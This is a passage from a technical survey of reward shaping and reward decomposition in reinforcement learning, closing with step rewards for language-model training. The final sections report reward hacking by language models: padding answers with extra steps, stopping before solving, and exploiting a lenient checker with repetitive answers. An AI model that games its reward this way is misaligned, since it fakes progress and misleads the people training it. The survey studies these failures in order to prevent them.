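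The guarantee also weakens if the potential depends on the learner's network or replay buffer. The state the policy acts on must then include the network or buffer, and Bahrpeyma warns that shaping that preserves the best policy in this enlarged process may not preserve it in the original environment.

### Advice about actions

People often find it easier to recommend an action than to rate a state. In 2003, Wiewiora and two colleagues extended shaping to potentials Φ(s, a) that depend on the action. The shaped Q-values are the original ones minus Φ(s, a), so the agent has to add Φ(s, a) back before it chooses. Suppose two actions have original Q-values of 1 and 0.9, and the advice gives the better one a potential of 0.5 and the other 0. Subtracting these potentials gives shaped values of 0.5 and 0.9, so an agent that skips the correction picks the worse action even though the advice favored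 the better one.

In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a method for turning any advice, such as "+1 for moving right or down", into a shaping reward. The agent learns a potential Φ alongside its Q-values, using the negative of the advice as the reward. Once Φ converges, Φ(s, a) equals −(advice) + γΦ(s′, a′), so the shaping reward γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) equals the advice. They claimed that the optimal policy would stay the same without any correction as long as Φ started at 0.

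*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020), which Harutyunyan co-authored, showed that this is wrong. The agent has to correct for the current potential, not the initial one. The error is clear once the potential has converged, because the agent then trains on the task reward plus an arbitrary bonus, which the shaping theorem was meant to avoid.

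The failure appeared in a test on a 2 × 2 grid, where an adviser rewarded moves away from the goal. Over 50 runs, the method didn't converge to the best policy, and more exploration didn't help. With the right correction it converged, but it learned more slowly than an agent with no advice, even when the adviser rewarded moves towards the goal. Good advice makes the potential more and more negative, so the latest correction is larger than the shaping rewards the agent received earlier. That correction counts against the recommended actions.

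Behboudian and colleagues propose leaving the reward alone. In their method, policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), the agent learns Q from the task reward and Φ from the advice, and takes the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

The weight ξ falls from 1 to 0 during training, so the advice guides exploration at first and eventually has no effect. PIES found the best policy on the small grid despite the bad advice. With good advice, it learned faster than the unadvised agent on a 20 × 20 grid and in Cart Pole.

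These tests somewhat favored PIES, because Behboudian and colleagues tuned how quickly ξ fell. On the small grid, the best setting was 5 episodes for the bad advice and 50 for the good. A designer who doesn't know how good the advice is can't choose the right setting in advance, and will either drop good advice too early or follow bad advice for too long.

### Exploration bonuses

Exploration bonuses usually depend on the agent's whole training history and can change the best policy. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, for instance, an agent trained with random network distillation (RND), a widely used bonus, tends to seek out danger near the skulls because risky situations remain novel.

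One way to preserve the best policy is to take back all the bonuses at the end of the episode. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* does this, but discounting makes the final penalty very large in long episodes. With γ = 0.99, bonuses with a discounted total of 1 over 1,000 steps require a penalty of 1/0.99⁹⁹⁹, or about 23,000, on the last step. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents trained this way never scored. Taking each bonus back one step later avoided the large penalty, but these agents still scored lower than those with the plain RND bonus.

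*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* presents an alternative called ADOPS, which changes a bonus only when it would alter the agent's preferences. The agent keeps separate value estimates for the task reward (V_E and Q_E) and the bonuses (V_I). For an action that is worse than the current policy at the task, so that Q_E is below V_E, the program adds this correction to the bonus F:

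min(0, V_E − Q_E + V_I − γV_I(s′) − F − ε)

Here ε is a tiny positive number. Suppose the action is 0.2 worse at the task, the bonus is 0.5, V_I is 1 and γV_I(s′) is 0.9. Taking the action yields 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 in present and future bonuses. This is 0.4 more than the usual 1, which would outweigh the loss of 0.2. The correction is −0.2 − ε, so the bonus falls to just under 0.3 and the action stays slightly worse overall. With a bonus of 0.2, the correction would be 0. A similar rule raises the bonus for actions that are at least as good as the current policy if the bonus would otherwise make them look worse.

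Unlike potential-based shaping, ADOPS allows the total bonus to depend on the agent's actions. Its proof assumes that the value estimates are accurate and that the learning algorithm never settles on a policy that could be clearly improved by changing one action in one state.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the version of ADOPS that phased in its corrections gradually had the best results, significantly better than plain RND over 20 runs (p = 0.038). This version starts with the uncorrected bonus because the value estimates ADOPS relies on are least accurate early in training. All three versions of ADOPS significantly outperformed PIES, which was adapted to fade out the RND bonus by the middle of training. PIES did well at first, but its score fell sharply as the bonus neared zero and never recovered, so the agent needed the bonus for longer than the fading schedule allowed. The evidence for ADOPS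 comes from this game alone.

### Potentials from a vision-language model

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* presents VLM-PBRS, a method for designers who can describe the goal in words but can't write a potential. Every 4,000 steps, the program shows a vision-language model 20 pairs of images from the agent's experience and asks which image in each pair is closer to the goal. The program trains a network to predict these preferences and maps the network's output to a potential between 0 and 0.9. This keeps the potential below the reward of 1 for reaching the goal, so the agent still has an incentive to reach it. After each round, the program recomputes all the shaping rewards in the replay buffer with the new potential.

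The experiments used small models (8 and 16 billion parameters) on seven simulated robot-arm tasks, with five runs each. A labeller that always chose the same side would be right 49.5% of the time.

| Task | Label accuracy | Learning compared with the sparse reward |
|---|---|---|
| Press button | 59.4% | Faster, and faster than with a handwritten dense reward |
| Open window | 54.7% | Faster |
| Open door | 48.5% | Slightly better |
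| Open drawer | 47.7% | Slightly better |
| Open microwave | 75.3% | Faster, but with less reliable convergence |
| Turn on burner | 70.2% | Faster, but with less reliable convergence |
| Flip light switch | 60.4% | Faster, but with less reliable convergence |

The last three tasks used a different model from the first four and were harder to explore, so accuracy doesn't predict the gain across the whole table. The model for the first four was also strongly biased towards the second image, choosing it in at least 80% of comparisons regardless of the order of the pair.

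Adding the learned preferences directly to the task reward was riskier. It worked about as well as VLM-PBRS on the window and microwave tasks but interfered with learning on the button, burner and light switch tasks. When the labels were no better than chance, it could do worse than using the sparse reward alone.

A separate test on the door task replaced the model's labels with simulated ones of a chosen accuracy, with 20 runs per accuracy level. Learning was clearly faster at 60% accuracy and above. Agents with mostly wrong labels tended to start off worse than agents with the sparse reward alone, but reportedly outperformed them overall. Wrong labels can't have guided these agents to the goal, but a positive potential may have helped because it acts like a high starting value. With γ = 0.99, a potential of 0.45 everywhere subtracts 0.0045 from the agent's reward at each step, which may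 be enough to keep it trying new things. Some of the gain from the model's labels could come from the same effect.

### Choosing a form of shaping

The right form depends mainly on what the designer knows and on whether it will change during training.

| What the designer has | What to use | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed potential and a table of Q-values | The potential as initial values, with no shaping reward | Whether the values are slightly too high or far too low |
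| A fixed potential and a neural network | A shaping reward, with a constant that suits the step reward and the network's initial outputs | What the agent earns when an episode ends in failure or at the time limit |
| A potential that improves during training | Potentials from the times of arrival, or both terms recomputed in the replay buffer | Whether learning stalls after each change |
| Advice about actions | PIES | Whether performance holds up once the advice has faded |
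| An exploration bonus that the agent needs throughout | The plain bonus as a baseline, then ADOPS if the agent starts chasing the bonus | The task reward on its own |
| Only a description of the goal and camera images | A potential from a vision-language model | Label accuracy on a few hundred pairs, shown in both orders |

Whichever form the designer chooses, it is worth doing one extra training run with a constant potential, equal to the average of the real one and set to 0 at the end of each episode. This gives the agent the same general optimism or pessimism but no information about where to go. If the agent learns just as fast, the task information in the real potential isn't helping, and the designer can get the same benefit by changing the initial values.

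## Splitting a reward into components

Unlike a shaping reward, decomposition leaves the total reward unchanged, so the best policy stays the same. The agent may still learn a worse policy, because it estimates a separate value for each component and chooses actions by the sum of these estimates. The sum is correct only if all the estimates are for the same policy.

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of n components, r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ. For any fixed policy, the Q-values then add up in the same way:

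Q(s, a) = w₁Q₁(s, a) + w₂Q₂(s, a) + … + wₙQₙ(s, a)

This holds because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, even when the components depend on each other. For example, if a policy in the four-room environment has expected discounted totals of 2 for squares, 1.5 for triangles and 0.5 for circles, then its expected return with weights of 1, 1 and −1 is 3. The components must have the same discount factor and the same policy.

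The best possible returns for the components don't add up like this. If the squares are on the left and the triangles are on the right, the best policy for squares goes left and the best one for triangles goes right, so no single policy can earn the sum of the two best returns.

### One policy for every component

*Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) describes an agent made of several subagents, each with its own component of the reward and its own Q-values. An arbitrator adds the subagents' Q-values for each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest total. In a neural network, each subagent corresponds to one head of the network.

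Adding the heads' values can select a compromise action that a vote would miss. Suppose one head gives actions A, B and C the values 10, 0 and 8, and another gives them 0, 10 and 8. Action C has the highest total, 16, although it doesn't have the highest value in either head.

Russell and Zimdars showed that the agent reaches a globally optimal policy if each subagent learns by Sarsa, while local Q-learning leads to worse behavior overall. The Sarsa update for component k is

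Qₖ(s, a) ← Qₖ(s, a) + α [ rₖ + γQₖ(s′, a′) − Qₖ(s, a) ]

where a′ is the action the whole agent takes next. Every head therefore estimates the return from the same policy. With local Q-learning, each head would use max Qₖ(s′, a′) instead, the value of the next action that is best for its own component.

Because Sarsa also learns from exploratory moves, the agent has to explore less and less to reach the best policy. Fatemi and Tavakoli (2022), in *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by using the next action with the highest total, a*, whether or not the agent takes it:

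Qₖ(s, a) ← Qₖ(s, a) + α [ rₖ + γQₖ(s′, a*) − Qₖ(s, a) ]

The weighted sum of the updates is the ordinary Q-learning update for the total reward. Fatemi and Tavakoli prove that the combined Q-values converge to the optimal Q-values with probability 1 for a broader family of algorithms that includes this one. All heads must use the same discount factor and learning rates.

They also warn that a head's value may not mean anything by itself, which matters when diagnosing an agent from these values. While a* is still changing, a head's value mixes the results of several policies. Once a* settles, each head's value converges to its component's return under the final policy. If two actions tie for best, a* can keep switching between them, and the heads' values can keep changing even though their total doesn't.

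The sum also shows that if the heads are tables over the full state, with the same starting total and step sizes, the agent learns exactly as fast as one that sees only the total reward. The split helps only if each head is easier to learn than the value of the total reward.

One way to do this is to give each head only the part of the state that affects its component. On a 10 × 10 grid with ten places where a fruit may lie, a single table needs up to 100 × 2¹⁰ = 102,400 states. A head for one fruit needs only the agent's position and whether that fruit is still there, so it has 200 states, and all ten heads together have 2,000.

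Splitting a reward may also make it easier to work out which earlier action earned it. *Sequence Compression Speeds Up Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramesh, Young and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that passes credit back directly over steps that a learned model can predict. The paper reports that a variant with factored rewards solves a typical hard credit-assignment problem. A likely reason is that random rewards from one component no longer interfere with credit for another.

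### Giving up optimality for easier learning

A head that sees only one fruit can't work out a*, because the agent's next move depends on the other fruits. van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately accept this limit. In the basic version of their Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA), each head learns the best return for its own component, as if nothing else mattered:

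Qₖ(s, a) ← Qₖ(s, a) + α [ rₖ + γ max Qₖ(s′, a′) − Qₖ(s, a) ]

The agent still acts on the sum of the heads' outputs. Van Seijen and colleagues acknowledge that this sum generally differs from the optimal Q-values. They aim for values that are easy to learn and still lead to a good policy.

In *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues tested how much easier such values are to learn. They placed five fruits on a 5 × 5 grid and computed the exact values of 1,000 random states in several ways. They then trained the same neural network to reproduce each set of values, and let an agent move to the neighboring square with the highest predicted value.

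The optimal return depends on the order in which the agent collects the fruits, and there are 120 possible orders. When each fruit's return is defined separately, a fruit at distance d contributes γᵈ regardless of the order, and the network only has to learn the sum. With perfect predictions, the optimal values led to much better policies than the separate returns, but with networks trained on 1,000 states, the agent did better with the separate returns. The network learned the separate returns even faster when it had one output per fruit. Their advantage disappeared as γ approached 1, because the agent started to get stuck.

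### The agent that waits forever

Suppose an agent stands at a junction and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Three directions lead to dead ends one step away, each with a fruit that gives a reward of 1 once. The fourth direction is a wall, so the agent can wait by walking into it. There is one head per fruit.

If each head learns the best return for its own fruit, waiting has a value of 0.9 for every head, because the agent could get that fruit on the next step. The total is 3 × 0.9 = 2.7. Moving to fruit A has a value of 1 for A's head. The agent would then need one step to go back and another to reach B or C, so the value for each of those heads is 0.9² = 0.81, and the total is 2.62. The agent therefore waits, and because waiting changes nothing, it waits forever and earns no reward.

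Collecting all three fruits would return 1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ ≈ 2.47. The heads predict 2.7 for waiting because each one counts on the agent's next move, and the agent can't move in three directions at once. If all the heads instead evaluate the policy that collects A, B and C in that order, the error disappears:

| What the heads estimate | Action | Head A | Head B | Head C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
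| Best return for each fruit alone | Wait | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.70 |
| Best return for each fruit alone | Go to A | 1 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 2.62 |
| Return under the shared policy | Wait once | 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.590 | 2.22 |
| Return under the shared policy | Go to A | 1 | 0.81 | 0.656 | 2.47 |

With n fruits in n different directions, separate heads value waiting at nγ and moving to a fruit at 1 + (n − 1)γ². Waiting therefore wins if

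(n − 1)γ² − nγ + 1 < 0

The left side factors into (γ − 1)((n − 1)γ − 1). Since γ is below 1, the first factor is negative, so the product is negative when the second factor is positive. The agent waits if

γ > 1/(n − 1)

The threshold is 0.5 for three fruits and 0.33 for four. With two fruits, the agent never waits, but the totals can be close. At γ = 0.9, they are 1.81 for moving and 1.80 for waiting, so a small error in a neural network's estimates could reverse their order.

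Laroche and colleagues call a state like this junction an attractor, and they find the same threshold of 0.5 in their own three-fruit example. They also prove that a deterministic task has no attractors if the agent can undo every move, no reward is negative, and γ is at most 1/(|A| − 1), where |A| is the number of actions. With four actions, a γ of 1/3 therefore rules out attractors, however many fruits there are.

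The junction formula gives the same threshold when there is a fruit in all four directions. With three fruits, the threshold is higher because no head assigns its highest value to the fourth direction. A γ above the general bound may therefore be safe in a particular task.

Breaking ties at random doesn't solve the problem, because waiting has a strictly higher total than any other action. With ε = 0.1, random exploration moves the agent onto one of the three fruits about once every 13 steps, and the agent then collects the other two, so the designer may not see the failure until they switch exploration off.

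Laroche and colleagues prove that a task has no attractors at any γ if no action is worse for any component than losing one turn. Their example is scheduling, where working on one job leaves the others unchanged. Movement tasks rarely meet this condition, because a step towards one goal is often a step away from another.

Even without attractors, optimizing the components separately can lead to worse policies, as it did for Levina and colleagues' ball-touching agents in 2025.

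### Comparing the updates

A third option is to have each head estimate its component's return under random moves. The sum of these estimates is exact because every head evaluates the same policy, but it is the value of moving at random. At the junction, the total is about 1.46 for waiting and about 1.67 for going to a fruit, so the agent goes.

Heads that evaluate random moves exaggerate danger. Suppose a fruit lies next to a trap with a reward of −10, and the discount factor is 0.9. After the agent takes the fruit, a random move has a 1 in 4 chance of leading into the trap, so the trap's head lowers the value of taking the fruit by at least 0.9 × 10/4 = 2.25. This may exceed the fruit's reward, even though a competent agent would take the fruit and walk away.

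Laroche and colleagues compared the options in Pac-Boy, a maze with 76 positions, 75 possible fruits and two ghosts that move at random. A fruit gives a reward of 1, and touching a ghost gives −10. The game has about 10²⁸ states, but each fruit's head received only the agent's position and whether that fruit was there. In the shared-policy version, each head had to use its own estimate of the agent's next action.

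| What the heads estimate | γ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best return for their own component | 0.9 | The agent went to the center and stayed until a ghost came close. It barely beat a linear Q-learner. |
| Best return for their own component | 0.4 | Near-optimal, and about 20 turns faster than the shared-policy version |
| Return under random moves | 0.9 | Better than a deep Q-network, but the agent rarely ate all the fruits |
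| Return under a guess at the shared policy | 0.9 | Near-optimal after 10 rounds of training |

The three versions with γ = 0.9 differ only in the update, so the waiting problem comes from taking a separate maximum for each head. Lowering γ to 0.4 removed the problem but made the agent short-sighted. A fruit that takes ten steps to reach is worth 0.4⁹ ≈ 0.0003 at the start, compared with 0.39 at γ = 0.9. When Laroche and colleagues added noise to the rewards, it drowned out the small values of distant fruits. The shared-policy heads did better than the γ = 0.4 heads, even when given 100 times the noise variance.

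The shared-policy update is guaranteed to reach the optimal policy only if every head receives the full state. *Multi-agent Markov Entanglement* (2025) analyzes several agents that each learn Q-values from their own partial observations. A local learner treats its observations as if they were complete, so its values converge to those of an averaged environment, where the probability of each next observation is an average over everything the learner can't observe.

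The same averaging affects heads with partial inputs, as a calculation at the junction shows. Suppose the agent collects A, B and C in that order. It stands at the junction twice while fruit B is still there. On the first visit, the return from B is 0.81, because the agent goes to A first. On the second, it is 1. A head that sees only the agent's position and fruit B can't tell these visits apart. From its point of view, the agent goes to B half the time and otherwise comes back two steps later. Its value V therefore satisfies

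V = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.81 × V

which gives V ≈ 0.84, the wrong value for both visits. An error of this size may not matter in a fruit maze, and Laroche and colleagues never saw their method fail to converge. But a designer who gives the heads less information loses the guarantee, even with the right update.

The components of the weighted sum also must not overlap. *Decomposition Methods with Deep Corrections for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes agents that have to avoid several things at once, with one value estimate for each. Suppose a car can brake, with a penalty of 2 for lost time, or swerve, which puts one of three pedestrians at risk for an expected loss of 5. If the value estimate for each pedestrian includes the lost time, the sum counts it three times. The totals are then −6 for braking and −5 for swerving, so the car swerves.

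The sum counts one delay three times. *Decomposition Methods with Deep Corrections* describes an alternative, which is to judge each action by its lowest value from any head. This gives −2 for braking and −5 for swerving. A cleaner solution is to give the delay its own component, so that the components add up to the task reward.

### How much of the gain comes from the split?

The best evidence for the split itself is van Seijen and colleagues' fruit-collection test. An agent starts at a random position on the 10 × 10 grid described earlier, with fruits in five of the ten places. Each fruit gives a reward of 1, and an episode ends after the last fruit or after 300 steps. HRA and an ordinary deep Q-network (DQN) used the same network, with 110 inputs, 250 hidden units and ten groups of four outputs. DQN trained on the error in the total, while HRA trained on the error in each component.

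HRA learned clearly better than DQN, even though both networks received the full state. HRA did best when its heads estimated the value of moving randomly, while DQN did best with the usual optimal target. So the best versions differed in the policy they evaluated as well as in whether they split the reward. Van Seijen and colleagues also tuned the learning rate and discount factor separately for each method.

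They then added knowledge about the task in three stages. First, they gave each head only the agent's position and its own fruit. This helped HRA, but the same network structure made DQN worse. Next, they told HRA which states had no reward left to collect. HRA improved a lot, because each head became a simple table. Finally, the heads learned how to reach each location even when there was no fruit there, which improved results further. The split made this knowledge easier to use, but these gains aren't due to the split alone.

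The results in the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man are more impressive and harder to interpret. HRA trained for about 150 million frames, and the A3C baselines that van Seijen and colleagues ran themselves trained for 800 million. These are the final scores from the game's fixed start and from random points in human games:

| Player | Fixed start | Random start |
|---|---|---|
| A3C with ordinary screen images | 2,168 | 626 |
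| A3C with separate object channels | 2,423 | 589 |
| Best earlier result | 6,673 | 2,251 |
| Human | 15,693 | 15,375 |
| HRA | 25,304 | 23,770 |

The object channels are images that each show the position of one kind of object. They made almost no difference to A3C, so they can't explain HRA's lead by themselves. But HRA had other advantages:

- A penalty of 1,000 for touching a ghost, which isn't part of the game's score.
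- Separate tables, close to 1,800 in all, for reaching each location on the game's four maps. Each covered about a thousand states, while the channels together have around 10⁷⁷.
- Handwritten weights for each kind of object.
- Two extra heads for exploration.

No A3C run in the comparison had the ghost penalty or the location tables, so the scores show that the combination worked but not how much the split contributed. The baselines are also old, and later deep-learning agents have scored far higher on this game without a handmade split.

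The ghost penalty caused its own problem. A pellet is worth 10 points, so a difference of 0.01 in a ghost's table between two moves was enough to outweigh it. The combined value of many pellets could offset this, but when only a few remained, the agent avoided ghosts instead of finishing the level. Its score rose to about 10,000 and then fell as its estimates of the danger improved.

van Seijen and colleagues solved this by rescaling the total for all the point-scoring objects to between 0 and 1 and changing the ghost weight to −10. The last pellet then carried as much weight as a full screen. This worked well, but the agent was no longer maximizing a fixed weighted sum of the components.

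HRA also reached 999,990 points, the highest score the game can display. For that run, it memorized sequences of actions that had completed a level and replayed them from the fixed start. This method relied on the game's predictability, so the score is weak evidence about the effect of splitting rewards.

### Learning the split

A designer chose the components for all these agents. If the environment provides only a total reward, a program has to find the components itself, and many splits that add up to the total are useless. For example, the program could give every component an equal share of each reward, or give everything to one component and nothing to the rest. Grimm and Singh (2019), in *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions*, rule these splits out by requiring that an agent pursuing one component collect a lot of it and little of the others.

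Their program trains one policy per component and maximizes

(what each policy collects of its own component) − (what it collects of the others)

Suppose an agent that pursues only squares collects 5 from squares and 1 from triangles. An agent that pursues only triangles collects 1 from squares and 5 from triangles, and an agent that pursues both collects 7 in total. Putting squares in one component and triangles in the other scores (5 + 5) − (1 + 1) = 8. Splitting every reward equally between the two components scores 7 − 7 = 0, because both components then lead to the same policy. Putting the whole reward in one component scores at most 7.

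Grimm and Singh tested this on a 5 × 5 grid with a reward in each corner. With four components, the program assigned one corner to each, and with two, it divided the grid into halves. Training was sometimes unstable, and in one run all four corners ended up in the same component. Giving more weight to the component that was collecting the least reward made this much less common. The program also has to restart the environment from chosen states, which a simulator allows but a real robot usually doesn't.

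The requirements favor splitting the reward into parts that the agent can collect separately, and this split may not match the designer's purposes. If every triangle lay next to a square, the program would do better to put both in one component, even if the designer cared about them for different reasons.

*Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) presents a method for learning a split without restarting the environment. A network predicts a probability distribution for the return from each component and combines these into a distribution for the total. It trains on the total, so it avoids the waiting problem. To prevent useless splits, an extra term in the training objective favors components whose best actions lead to different total returns.

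The combination treats the components as independent. For example, if two components each return 0 or 1 with equal probability, the predicted total is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. But if the agent always earns exactly one of the two rewards because it doesn't have time for both, the true total is always 1.

Lin and colleagues compared this method with Rainbow, a strong deep Q-learner at the time, on six Atari games with three runs each. With equal network capacity, the split version did significantly better. In the submarine game Seaquest, one component mainly covered rescuing divers and refilling oxygen, and the other covered shooting sharks. An agent that followed only the shark component soon ran out of oxygen. Lin and colleagues chose games with several sources of reward, so these results don't show that a learned split helps in general.

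### Reusing components when the weights change

Designers often want to change the weights on the components after training. With Q-decomposition, new weights change the best policy, so the heads have to learn the new policy's returns. Successor features, which Barreto and colleagues introduced in 2017, avoid some of this relearning by storing the component returns of several fixed policies.

For each stored policy, the agent learns a list ψ(s, a) of the expected discounted total of each component. Multiplying this list by any weights gives the policy's Q-values for those weights. Suppose an agent in the four-room environment has stored two policies, with these totals for the best first action of each:

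| Stored policy | Squares | Triangles | Circles | Value with weights 1, 1, −1 | Value with weights 0, 0, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks squares | 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Seeks triangles | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

With weights of 1, 1 and −1, the agent takes the first action of the triangle policy. It repeats the comparison at every step, so it can switch between policies. Barreto and colleagues proved that, if the stored values are exact, the resulting policy is at least as good as every stored policy from every state.

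The resulting policy may still be far from optimal. With weights of 0, 0 and 1, the best stored policy collects only 1 from circles, because neither policy was trained to collect them. The designer should therefore store policies that cover the range of likely weights, and train further if the new weights are very different. Successor features also can't account for a component that isn't in the list, and the stored values become wrong if the environment's dynamics change.

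HRA's location tables in Ms. Pac-Man work similarly. They estimate how readily random moves lead to each location, so the program can use the same table for a pellet or a ghost and change only the weight.

Pareto Q-learning, which Aronis and colleagues combined with reward machines in 2026, stores every useful trade-off, so the designer doesn't have to guess which weights to train for. In larger environments, this takes a lot of memory.

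### When to split, and which update to use

Splitting a reward is worth trying if the designer can calculate the components separately and each depends on a small part of the state. Van Seijen and colleagues argue that even two or three components can help, because the number of states grows quickly with the number of variables. If the weights are fixed and a table over the full state is small enough to learn, ordinary Q-learning is enough.

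The shared-action update of Fatemi and Tavakoli is the safest default. It has the same guarantee as Q-learning when it uses full-state tables, but loses that guarantee when the inputs are smaller. Even then, the program can compute the shared action a* from all the heads together, which avoids the problem of agents waiting because each head takes its own maximum.

Separate maxima make sense when the shared values are too hard to learn and either the components don't compete or a low γ is acceptable. The designer can use the heads' outputs to check whether the agent will wait instead of acting. For each state in a sample, the designer compares the highest total among the actions that change the state with γ times the weighted sum of each head's highest value. If the second number is larger, the agent will wait. At the junction, the two numbers are 2.62 and 2.7, so it waits there.

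Random-move heads suit navigation tasks with few dangers, especially if objects move or their weights change. Successor features are a better choice if the designer expects new weights and needs stronger policies than random-move values can provide.

Whichever update the designer uses, the fair comparison is with a learner that has the same network, inputs and extra rewards but doesn't split the reward. If the two do equally well, the improvement came from the added knowledge, and the designer can keep that knowledge and drop the split.

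## Step rewards and rubrics in language-model training

Developers who train large language models by reinforcement learning face the same choices. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, an action adds the next piece of text, and one complete answer is an episode. The reward usually comes only at the end. For a math problem or a program, a checker can compare the result with the correct one and return 1 or 0. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this an outcome reward. It is easy to compute wherever a checker exists, but it doesn't identify which reasoning step caused the success or failure.

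Most of the studies below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The program samples a group of answers to the same prompt and calculates an advantage for each:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training then makes answers with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. If one of four answers is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the advantages are 1.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. Every token (a word or part of a word) gets the advantage of its whole answer, so if a wrong answer has nine good steps and then one mistake, all ten steps become less likely. If all the answers earn the same reward, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that prompt. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) studies this problem.

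### Training a step scorer

Step rewards usually come from a second model, called a process reward model, which scores the latest step given the problem and the answer so far. One way to train it is on human labels. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) replaced the output layer of a 7-billion-parameter math model with one that produces a single score. They trained the model to classify steps as right or wrong using PRM800K, a dataset in which people had marked the steps of math solutions.

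Human labels are expensive, so other researchers estimate the score automatically. They have a model finish the partial solution several times and count how often it reaches the correct answer. If 6 of 8 attempts succeed, the step scores 0.75. This score estimates the step's Q-value, and producing it takes a lot of computation.

A newer method needs only labels for final answers. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the scorer writes out its reasoning, marks each step, and then predicts whether the final answer is correct. Only this prediction earns a reward, but checking the steps carefully helps the scorer get it right. With 3,200 labelled solutions, a 4-billion-parameter scorer reached an F1 score of 85.2 on ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in math solutions. It beat every trained step scorer in the comparison, though not OpenAI's o1-mini.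 A model in training can move towards solutions its scorer misjudges, which ProcessBench does not test because its set of solutions is fixed.

If a worked solution is available, a program can compare steps directly. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) does this with school math problems, rewarding the share of correct steps and mixing it with the outcome reward:

R = λ × (share of correct steps) + (1 − λ) × (1 if the final answer is correct, otherwise 0)

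It tests λ at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and the choice matters a lot when an answer takes a different route from the worked solution. Suppose a correct answer matches one step in four, while a wrong answer matches three in four. With λ = 0.9, the correct answer earns 0.325 and the wrong one earns 0.675. The correct answer earns more only if λ is below 2/3.

Researchers first used step scorers to choose among finished answers. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues released PRM800K and showed that step labels could improve mathematical reasoning. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) cites this and later work as evidence that step scorers help more than scorers of final answers, particularly in mathematics. Given 1,024 answers to each problem in the MATH dataset, Cheng and colleagues' scorer picked a correct one 62.6% of the time, compared with 57.4% for taking the most common answer and 42.4% for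 a single attempt.

### Summing the scores

Using the same scores as training rewards is harder. In January 2025, DeepSeek listed step rewards among its unsuccessful attempts in developing the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and gave three reasons. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning, and it is hard to determine whether an intermediate step is correct. A learned scorer also invites reward hacking, in which the model raises its reward without doing the task better, and retraining the scorer to prevent this complicates training.

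Adding up the scores makes hacking easy. Ten steps at 0.8 earn 8, while five steps at 0.8 earn 4, so the model can double its reward by splitting each step in two. Cheng and colleagues identify this sum as the main cause of the failures. In one of their training examples, a wrong answer had three steps of preliminary thinking followed by six steps of solution, with these scores:

| Part of the answer | Step scores | Sum |
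|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 0.97, 0.75, 0.99 | 2.71 |
| Solution | 0.90, −0.53, 0.70, −0.70, −0.22, −0.32 | −0.17 |

The scorer correctly gave negative scores to the wrong steps, but the total was still 2.54. The model would have received a higher total, 2.71, if it had stopped before trying to solve the problem. Models trained on the sum learned to do this.

Cheng and colleagues replace the sum with the lowest score. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score as its return, and later steps get 0. In practice, they use a smooth version that multiplies each score r by a weight proportional to exp(−r/T), where T sets how strongly the worst step dominates. In the example with T = 1, every step has a negative return. The first step gets −0.14, and the first wrong step gets the lowest return, −0.32.

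The experiments used three base models. Training collapsed almost immediately when the method summed the step rewards. When it took their minimum instead, the models performed about as well as models trained on checked final answers, and needed 30% as many training steps. The best model based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B combined step rewards with a 10% share of checked answers, and averaged 53.3% on five math benchmarks. This supports using step rewards to speed up learning when a checker is available, rather than to replace the checker.

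Using the minimum also favors short answers, because another step can lower it but never raise it. The three thinking steps alone have a minimum of 0.75, compared with −0.70 for the full attempt. Cheng and colleagues saw models reduce their answers to one step or none, and they changed how they calculate the baseline to prevent the one-step case. Training also collapsed within five updates when the checker accepted long, repetitive answers as correct.

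*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses another problem, which is that step scorers can rate a wrong answer highly because each step reads well. It adds the step scores to the outcome reward after subtracting the wrong answers' average score from each wrong answer's score. If four answers are all wrong and score 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, their adjusted scores are 0.3, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.3. The model can therefore learn from a group of answers that are all wrong, which it can't do from the outcome reward alone. But it still learns to prefer the wrong answers that read best, so the method depends on higher scores also reflecting better reasoning.

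### Rewarding progress

Another way to stop a model from padding its answers is to reward each step by the change in the estimated chance of success. If a scorer's estimates are 0.3 before the first step and then 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the three steps earn 0.2, −0.1 and 0.5. The total is 0.6, the final estimate minus the initial one. Fifty steps between the same two estimates would also earn 0.6 in total, and a step that only restates the question earns 0. This is a potential-based shaping reward with the estimate as the potential and γ = 1, so it telescopes like the others.

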